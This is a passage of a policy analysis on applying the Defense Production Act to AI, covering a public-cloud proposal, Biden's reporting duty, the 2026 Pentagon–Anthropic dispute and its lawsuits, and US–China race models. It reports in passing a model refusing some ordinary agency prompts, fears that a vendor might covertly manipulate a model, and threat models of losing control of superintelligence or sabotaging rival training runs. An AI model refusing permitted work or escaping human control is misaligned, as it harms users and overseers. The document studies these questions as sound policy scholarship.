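One proposal would use the act to help people who cannot afford the AI companies' prices. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a paper for Vanderbilt University's policy research centre, argues that a few companies control most of the computing power that AI depends on, so they can charge start-ups and researchers high prices and make decisions that affect everyone. Dodge wants the government to buy GPUs and run its own cloud, a pool of computers that people use over the internet. Federal agencies would probably use it first, and it could later open to the public. The government already had a pilot programme that gave researchers computing time, but it appeared to run on private companies' clouds.

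Under Dodge's plan, the president would first declare GPUs essential to national defence. Since 2003, the Defense Production Act's definition of national defence has included protecting critical infrastructure, some of it "cyber-based". Title III of the act allows the government to buy essential items "for Government use or resale". The president could waive the usual $50 million limit and use Title I to put the government's order first. Dodge compares this with the Biden administration's use of the act in 2022 to relieve a shortage of baby formula.

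The money would come from the DPA Fund, to which Congress appropriated $588 million for fiscal 2024. Nvidia's H100, a leading processor when Dodge wrote, cost up to $30,000. At that price, the whole appropriation would have bought about 20,000 of them, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. That is far too few to compete with the largest AI companies, but a great many for university researchers.

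A priority rating would suit such an order much better than a DX rating would suit everything in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". Dodge admits that buying scarce chips could displace important private users, but the delay would be short. If Nvidia ships five million processors a year, an order for 20,000 would take up about a day and a half of its output. The cloud would also need only about 26 megawatts, which is easier to find than the hundreds of megawatts a large private site requires.

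The legal case is weaker than the practical one. Title III exists to build up domestic industry, and its money is supposed to go to domestic sources. A court might doubt that buying processors made in Taiwan meets either condition. It might also doubt that computing time for start-ups has much to do with defence, although Congress has already broadened that term considerably. Dodge adds that AI could help plan wind and solar farms, which the act encourages, but the same argument would justify buying almost any computer.

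Dodge's plan doesn't depend on premise 1, because a public cloud could be worth having even if no country gains a lasting lead in AI. Its success would depend on who got to use the machines and what they did with them. Dodge acknowledges that Congress could also pay for the cloud through an ordinary appropriation. The act's main attraction here is that a president could start without waiting for Congress, which also worries the act's critics.

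## Government demands on AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Most proposals for using the Defense Production Act on AI concern what AI companies buy, but the government has also directed the act at the companies themselves. In 2023 President Biden used it to learn what they were building, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic sell its models without restrictions. These two episodes test premise 3, that the statute covers what the leader needs, for a product made up of software and research.

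### Biden's reporting duty

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety. One section required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were building, or planned to build, the most powerful models. Its stated purpose was the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". The section relied on the government's power to gather information under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, so it did not make any company sell, change or withhold a model.

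Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the work from spies and saboteurs, who held the model's weights, and how those weights were guarded. The weights are the numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. Companies also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

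The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. For a language model, a common estimate is

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters would cross the line at about 17 trillion tokens. If a company used 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training would take nearly five months. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the time, at about a fifth of the threshold, so the duty was meant for the next generation.

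A computing threshold is easy to apply because a company knows how much computing it plans to use before training starts. It is a less reliable measure of danger, since better methods let a company build an equally capable model with less computing.

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) recalls in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Republicans called the reporting duty "overreach". Their best legal argument was that Title VII lets the president collect information to administer the act, and Biden was not planning any rated order or loan that the safety tests would help administer. But the same provision expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and Baker had proposed something very similar in 2021. Training plans and computing clusters fit that purpose well. Red-team results fit it less well, although the government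 could reply that it cannot depend on a product without knowing how it fails.

No developer challenged the reporting duty in court. The largest had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would share information about AI risks, so they had little reason to fight it. The duty also gave officials no power to block a model, so the "gatekeeper" that the National Taxpayers Union feared did not yet exist. However, a government that wanted to license models would probably start by asking for reports.

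In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The Republican platform that year promised to repeal what it called a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished its rule. Because the law keeps most such reports confidential, outsiders can't tell how much officials learned from the ones they received.

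### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision.

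That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include similar wording in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons. The company also believed that AI changed what surveillance could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

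Hegseth wanted "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the practical case for the government on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer objects to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

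That is a serious concern, because a commander has to know in advance what a system may do. Anthropic could answer that it had no physical control over its models. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter a model after delivery or shut one down, so the two limits were only promises in a contract. But contractual limits can still cause trouble in a crisis. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which would be a worrying arrangement during a battle.

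On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which conflicted with labelling its maker a supply chain risk.

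Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

### What happened when the deadline came

At 3:47 p.m., before the 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that depended on it had up to six months to comply. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with the company. Lawfare, a national security law publication, noted that the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat. But Trump warned that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic was unhelpful during the transition.

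The talks continued for a few more days. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of its designation the same day, and the two sides did not reach an agreement. On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the Pentagon had relied on two supply chain laws. The dates for the second case come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

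| | California case | Washington, D.C. case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 military procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: court suspends the government's measures | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
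| Next step | Government's appeal of the March ruling, on hold | Anthropic's request for a rehearing, filed 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government's lawyers had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin treated the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence against the government, because officials who really feared sabotage by Anthropic would not try to force it to supply the armed forces.

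The Washington judges were more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active war. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in September accepted that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, having called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*).

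Katsas made the stronger point at the same hearing that even if the Pentagon could test the Claude it already had, it would soon need a newer one, because AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today". A buyer of AI depends on the seller's future conduct much more than a buyer of steel does. That supports the Pentagon's wish for a supplier it trusts, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for non-military work.

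The Washington case was still open in late November, with no settlement. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed similar panel rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026) reported in October for the news site DefenseScoop that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials had urged the court to do so, arguing that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported that the Pentagon expected to complete that move by October. Other parts of the government had begun using the company's newer model, Mythos.

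Neither court has had to decide what the Defense Production Act allows. The answer depends on what exactly the government demands.

### Priority access to an existing model

Two phrases in the main clause of Title I matter for AI. The power to make firms accept defence contracts is "for the purpose of assuring" that those contracts take priority, and the power to allocate applies "upon such conditions" as the president considers necessary.

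The Pentagon would have a very strong case if it demanded only priority access when Anthropic's servers were busy. Rozenshtein calls this kind of priority order the act's "workhorse" and notes that the government already uses it for software and computing services. A court would not see this as a vast new power, and an order to serve one customer before another does not make a company express any opinion.

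Anthropic's best reply would be that the Pentagon gets priority but must accept the usual terms. A supplier may not give a rated order worse terms than comparable unrated orders, but the rules do not entitle the government to better ones. Anthropic's existing restrictions would therefore still apply.

Priority would also have helped little in this dispute. Anthropic supplied the model, and the Pentagon or its contractors ran it. If they were short of computing power, they needed to place a rated order with the cloud company that owned the processors.

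The rules are harder to apply to a model that a company has built but not released. If the company used the model only for its own research, it could rely on the exception for items that a firm makes for itself and does not sell. Such models would matter most if AI research speeds itself up, yet the ordinary rules may not cover them. The Commerce Department can direct the company to accept the order anyway, but the company could then ask a court whether the statute allows this.

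### The same model without the seller's limits

Hegseth was most likely demanding the existing Claude without the two contractual restrictions. The government would argue that this is the same product, since its weights and abilities would not change and Anthropic itself says it has no technical means of enforcing the limits. If the priority power did not cover the request, the government could turn to the allocation power and argue that the phrase "upon such conditions" plainly covers the terms of use.

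Anthropic would argue that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. The exceptions for items a firm does not supply and for buyers who reject its regular terms support that argument, but they protect a company only if the Commerce Department does not direct otherwise.

The company could then rely on the statute. Its power to compel acceptance of orders exists to assure priority, and the Pentagon was not complaining that other customers' orders came first. The allocation power is for distributing scarce goods, as the government did with copper during the Korean War, but there is no shortage to manage when one more copy of Claude takes nothing from another customer. Under the major questions doctrine, a judge would also want clearer statutory language before letting the president rewrite any company's software licensing terms.

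The First Amendment would help Anthropic less with this demand. The company has a right to criticise the Pentagon's policy, as Lin ruled, but a customer's use of a tool is not obviously the seller's speech.

Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the act applies to AI, told Rozenshtein that neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government, although he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. The argument about sharing seems stronger than he allows, but judges who defer to the Pentagon during a war might well read the word "conditions" broadly.

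If the law lets a president remove the limits a seller places on a model's use, a later president could use the same reading to impose limits, or to allocate a model only to users whom officials consider safe. Republicans who objected to the reports Biden required from AI companies would have much more reason to object to these powers.

### A retrained model

Deleting a contract clause might not give the Pentagon everything it wanted, because companies also train their models to refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem. If a model refused to help select targets, the Pentagon would need a different model.

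The government's best argument for forced retraining is that the act's definition of "service" includes the development of a critical technology item. The act also applies to anyone "capable" of performing a contract, and does not explicitly require the firm to have done the same job before. Anthropic is certainly capable, and it already makes special versions of Claude for national security users, so the government could describe a retrained Claude as one more version.

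Anthropic could answer that a version of Claude without those refusals is a new product. The California court accepted that Claude cannot be updated like ordinary software and must instead be replaced with a new model. Baker notes that agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency have claimed the power to make firms supply things they do not ordinarily make, but argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to grant that power. The major questions doctrine strengthens this argument.

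The closest precedent comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock iPhones, in one case by writing new software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests, saying the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". The Defense Production Act is much less vague and lets the president compel production, so the government would start from a stronger legal position than the FBI did.

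The First Amendment matters most here. A company can argue that training a model involves choosing which values its answers express, and that an order to change them is like an order to rewrite an editorial. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised some algorithmic choices as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle goes. The government would reply that it is buying a military tool and does not care what opinions it expresses. That reply is more convincing for software that identifies vehicles in photographs than for a model that answers questions in words.

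A company would probably defeat an order to retrain its model, but this would be less certain during a major war, or if the government asked for a small change that the company had already made for another customer.

### How a threat works without an order

A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and within days ask a judge to suspend the order. Hegseth never issued one. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour.

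Suppose a company values its usage limits at $200 million and thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of defeating an order. If fighting would cost it $500 million in lost customers whether it won or lost, the expected cost of fighting is $580 million, compared with $200 million for giving in. The company should therefore give in, even though it expects to win.

After the February announcements, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. These losses came from the ban, which was a greater threat to the company than the Defense Production Act, under which the maximum fine is $10,000.

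Unlike a ban, the act could prevent Anthropic from refusing to sell to the Pentagon. A company that is free to stop selling can keep its limits by giving up the customer, but a valid Title I order would require it to continue supplying the Pentagon without those limits.

Threats also leave less for a court to review, and they can affect companies that were not themselves threatened. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the February meeting, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work. They may have agreed with the terms, but a company negotiating today knows what happened to Anthropic when it refused. Anthropic warned in its request for a rehearing that other firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

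The tactic has limits. It failed with Anthropic, whose leaders said that giving up the restrictions would "erode the very purpose" of the company. Once the government had carried out its other threat, Lin could also use Hegseth's statements as evidence of his motives.

### The DPA Modernization Act

A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would somewhat restrict this kind of pressure by tying the priority power in Title I to a declared emergency. An AI company that received an order could then argue in court that the order did not address that emergency.

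Presidents can declare national emergencies easily. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define a national emergency, and Congress can end one early only with a resolution that the president can veto. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have for more than four decades renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Trump's energy emergency of January 2025 already supports the coal and grid determinations.

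A decades-long rivalry with China is hard to call an emergency in the ordinary sense. If presidents and courts held to that sense, the government could not use Title I for most of the rivalry. It might also lose the Pentagon's routine ratings, many of which are for weapons programmes unrelated to a crisis. Presidents who read the word loosely would declare an emergency over AI and renew it every year, so the new condition would restrain them very little. Congress could avoid both problems by keeping ordinary ratings available at all times and requiring an emergency only for orders that make a firm accept unfamiliar work or new terms.

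The bill's changes to Title III are better suited to a long rivalry. According to the Congressional Research Service, purchases and subsidies above the spending threshold would no longer need an act of Congress. The threshold for notifying Congress would rise from $50 million to $100 million, and the president could no longer waive the notice for loans and guarantees. The fund that pays for these projects could carry up to $2 billion into the next year, instead of $750 million. Officials could therefore plan over several years without relying on emergency waivers. The emergency condition applies only to Title I, so a future president could still try to use Title VII to bring back the reports Biden required.

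In mid-August, four months after the House Financial Services Committee's unanimous vote on the bill, no senator had introduced a companion bill. Congress had not enacted the House bill by 8 December.

### What the act can reach in a research company

For AI companies, premise 3 is strongest when the government wants information or priority access to something the company already sells. It is uncertain when the government wants new terms, and weak when it wants new research.

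Even a lawful order for an AI model would be less useful to the Pentagon than an order for steel. Steel can be weighed and sampled, but a model has too many possible uses to test them all, and a reluctant company could retrain one badly without anyone being able to prove it. The majority in the Washington case thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would tamper with a model it sold willingly. By that reasoning, a model the company made under compulsion would be a greater risk.

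An order would also lose its value quickly. A machine tool that the government obtained in 1944 was still good in 1946, but a copy of today's best AI model may be second-rate within a year. To stay ahead, the government would need each new model from the company, and therefore the researchers who build them. Title I excludes contracts of employment, so those researchers could resign. Only one scientist seems to have left Los Alamos in 1944 over the purpose of the bomb, but AI researchers can easily find other work. In the California case, 38 people at major AI companies signed a brief warning that the government's measures would discourage open debate about AI's dangers.

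Competition between sellers gave the Pentagon an easier way to get a model on terms it accepted than an order under the Defense Production Act. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Title I of the Act would matter more if a single company were far ahead and refused to sell. In that case, the government would also depend most on the willing work of that company's staff.

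## The United States and China: is AI a race, and what does racing cost?

The US government called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the AI Race* and included more than 90 policy actions. In *Beyond the Space Race*, the Stimson Center asked what the country was "racing for or towards". The answer matters for premise 1, that being first or ahead in AI brings a large and lasting advantage, and for premise 5, that mobilising does more good than harm. A permanent lead would justify more danger than six months of better software would.

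### What each side is trying to do

American leaders talk mostly about building the most advanced AI before China does. Since October 2022, the government has also tried to slow China by restricting exports of the best AI chips. It tightened the restrictions again just before the two presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

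China's published plans focus more on using AI than on inventing the most powerful kind. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely the country should use AI agents and devices, but no target for building AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) concludes that American companies are racing to AGI but China is not. Kulacki (2025) takes a similar view in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*.

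This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba, two of China's main AI developers, have both named AGI as a goal, and a government doesn't have to announce its most ambitious project. The American chip controls also make Chinese intentions harder to judge, because the apparent absence of an AGI project could mean either that China doesn't want one or that it can't buy enough processors for one.

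American companies are also racing each other. If every Chinese laboratory closed tomorrow, OpenAI would still have to compete with Anthropic and Google for customers. In Richardson's terms, much of the American build-up comes from g, the growth that would happen anyway, rather than k, the reaction to a rival country.

### How far behind Chinese models are

On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best American models on public sale. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated this from benchmark scores. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated a wider gap in cybersecurity, where downloadable models trailed by about half a year (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

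American companies have stronger models they have not released, so their real lead is probably longer than three months, though Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide, since developers can train models to do well on them. CEPA, a think tank that dislikes the "arms race" metaphor, asks how anyone would measure who is ahead.

The lead is short partly because knowledge spreads. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and a company can train its own model on a stronger model's answers. A new product also shows competitors that something is possible, which saves them from exploring dead ends.

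The short American lead weakens the case for mobilisation. American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, yet their released models are only months ahead. If such a large advantage in chips has produced a lead of months, somewhat more chips would probably not extend it to years. Defenders of chip controls can reply that the gap would be even smaller without the controls. They can also point out that computing power determines how many copies of a model a country can run. With ten times as many copies of an equally good model, one country could get much more research or military planning done than the other.

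### Whether there is a finish line

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions the belief that whoever finishes first gains a permanent advantage. The best argument for that belief is that AI may speed up AI research.

Suppose the amount of research a country's AI can do doubles every d months. A country that is L months ahead can then do 2^(L/d) times as much research as its rival. If doubling takes a year, a three-month lead gives it 19 per cent more. If progress speeds up until doubling takes a month, the same lead gives it eight times as much as its rival.

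The leader would still have to use this advantage before the rival caught up. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, but did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. A superintelligent system might disable a rival's programme without a war, which nuclear weapons could not do, but this is speculation. Present evidence supports the claim in premise 1 that being ahead is valuable, but the claim that the advantage lasts depends mainly on a future acceleration.

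### Is it an arms race?

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argues that the United States and China are not in an AI arms race. Scharre, a defence analyst, compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general technology with both military and civilian uses. He also applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries, caused by their rivalry. Military budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by 20 to 25. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research in fiscal 2020 at $5 billion, only about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

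Scharre still held this view in a later interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. He estimated that AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the defence budget and described the rivalry as an "adoption competition", won by the armed force that learns to use the technology best.

The spending test works well for battleships and missiles, which are expensive, but it could miss a race for something cheap. The Manhattan Project, for example, took only a small share of American war spending. The test also leaves out private spending, which is most of the money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 could reach almost 150 times the Pentagon figure for 2020. Scharre answers that private companies mostly don't invest in weapons, but this is less convincing now that the Pentagon has begun to rely on commercial models.

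Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race" in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*. PEASEC, the Darmstadt research group where two of them work, reports that governments mix economic and security aims with a desire for status, and that countries rarely take the opportunities they have to cooperate across borders. "Technological race" describes this rivalry well enough if we remember that the Chinese government may have a different goal.

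Military competition in AI can be dangerous even if "arms race" is the wrong name for it. Scharre thinks AI creates a security dilemma, because a country that automates its forces to react faster puts pressure on others to do the same, until people can no longer control the pace of a battle. He also fears that armed forces will skip tests, as happened with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet a funding deadline, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Competition with a foreign rival could create deadlines that are harder to postpone.

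### How a race trades safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.

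The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its two choices are worth:

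overtake: s − Δ

concede: s × (1 − e)

Overtaking is better if s − Δ is greater than s − se, which means that s is greater than Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team to overtake, so it chooses

s = Δ/e

or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team then expects a payoff of 0.2 whether it overtakes or concedes, so it gains nothing by reducing safety to overtake. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the second team would expect 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from conceding, so it would overtake.

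The table shows what might happen if the leader's government mobilised industry to extend the lead.

| Situation | Lead (Δ) | How much each side minds losing (e) | Safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mobilising | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Longer lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Longer lead, more hostility | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Rival closes the gap again, more hostility | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |

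In this model, mobilising makes the world safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than hostility does. A lead that is 50 per cent longer only just offsets a rise in hostility (e) from 0.5 to 0.75. The last row is the most worrying, because the rival can mobilise too. The leader has then paid to mobilise but is no further ahead, and takes more risks than before.

The model also gives some support to a single national project. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every team knows the others' capabilities, and e is 1. The average chance of disaster is then 83 per cent with five teams and 67 per cent with two. The merger of American companies that Aschenbrenner predicts would therefore reduce the danger if it did not provoke China.

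More surprisingly, information can make disaster more likely. With two teams and the same assumptions, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, and 67 per cent if both teams know both, because teams that see a close rival cut their precautions.

Accurate information can still make a leader safer when it corrects a bias, as better photographs did when they calmed American fears of a missile gap. The ignorant teams in the model are not biased, unlike the American analysts of 1960. Suppose a leader with a real lead of 0.3 believes its lead is only 0.1. If e is 0.5, it will choose a safety level of 0.2, when it would have chosen 0.6 had it known its real lead.

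### What the model leaves out

The numbers, including the 60 per cent, are illustrations rather than forecasts, and nobody can measure e. The model also assumes much of premise 1, since in it the first AI settles everything and losing teams get no second chance. If leads in AI are temporary, teams have less reason to gamble on being first.

Armstrong and colleagues mention several possible refinements, such as uncertain estimates of capability, different levels of hostility between different teams, and a race that unfolds over time. The model also omits other things that matter for policy. It assumes that more safety always means less speed, but a company that learns to control its AI systems may also sell more of them, and one team's safety research can help the others. Teams in the model can't inspect or sabotage each other. Most importantly, the model assumes that the leader always uses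 its lead to improve safety. A real government might use a longer lead to stay further ahead, in which case mobilising would not improve safety.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The danger depends on how far the leading AI model is ahead of a safety benchmark. The companies are more likely to slow down together if safety research moves quickly, if the danger is greater, and if they care more about the future. But in the paper's main example, even safety research that is nearly as fast as AI development can't rule out both companies racing because each expects the other to, so they may still need some way to agree to slow down.

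### What talk of a race can do

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that describing AI development as a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, by making careful debate harder and turning possible partners into enemies. If this rhetoric started a real race, developers would have a reason to cut corners on safety, and the risk of conflict would rise. A winner might also emerge, leaving a great deal of power with very few people. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers and governments describe AI as a shared project instead.

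Ó hÉigeartaigh later co-wrote a paper tracing how American technology companies spread the story of a race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on that paper, finds the story in newspaper advertisements, industry white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". This argument helps companies that want lighter regulation or public money, much as claims of a missile gap helped the maker of the Atlas missile. It may still be true, but officials should want evidence from people who don't stand to gain from it.

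*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, argues against the idea of a two-sided race with one winner. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, its contributors worry less about whether the race story is accurate than that it could become self-fulfilling. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this happens when rhetoric raises the enmity between teams (e), because the leader then takes more risks even though its lead hasn't changed.

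Experimental evidence gives some support to this worry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind became more likely to choose unsafe development. If governments react the same way, a false warning that China is ahead could do more harm than a vague claim that the two countries are racing. But a game with small stakes isn't enough to predict how a president would behave with the country's survival at risk.

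*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play a similar game. The models tended towards extreme strategies, while people's choices varied more. A government that asked an AI model for advice on such a race might therefore get more one-sided advice than it would from a group of officials.

### Two kinds of dilemma

People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears that the other won't.

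The experiment on falling behind can be either, depending on the level of risk. Unsafe development is faster and earns more, but a company that always chooses it has some chance of losing everything when the race ends. The table shows a company's expected score at two levels of that risk, calculated from the experiment's payoffs.

| Choices | 30% risk | 60% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 59 | 59 |
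| It is unsafe, rival is safe | 85 | 49 |
| Both unsafe | 48 | 27 |
| It is safe, rival is unsafe | 5 | 5 |

At a 30 per cent risk, a company does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 60 per cent, it does better by matching its rival's choice, so the game is a trust dilemma. For companies that always make the same choice, the game changes from one to the other at a risk of about 52 per cent. Above about 92 per cent, being safe is better whatever the rival does.

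In this game, a company that takes risks endangers only itself. A disaster with superintelligence could also ruin the careful side. Because a company can't escape that danger by being careful alone, it has less reason to avoid risks, but both sides have more reason to want an agreement.

In a trust dilemma, an agreement to stop racing may hold if each side can see that the other has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat if it could, so the agreement also needs penalties. Which dilemma the two countries face depends on how dangerous superintelligence is, so people who disagree about whether to race may really disagree about that danger.

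Katzke and Futerman also argue that the case for racing undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first, which together give a country about to lose a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. A country in a hurry is also more likely to lose control of the system, and a government that succeeds would hold enough power to endanger democracy at home. Stronger evidence for premise 1 therefore makes premise 5 harder to defend.

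Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control. It also predicts that a race would bring secrecy, leaving the public less able to object.

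These arguments are strongest against a race to superintelligence. They are weaker against measures such as using a purchase commitment to build a transformer factory, because Beijing has little reason to see that as a threat to its survival.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect countries to respond to a rival's bid for superintelligence with sabotage. If one country came close to dominance, others could hack its data centres, corrupt its training runs or, in the extreme, bomb the buildings. They argue that this threat would deter any country from making the attempt, and call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, partly because China would notice the huge facilities and respond.

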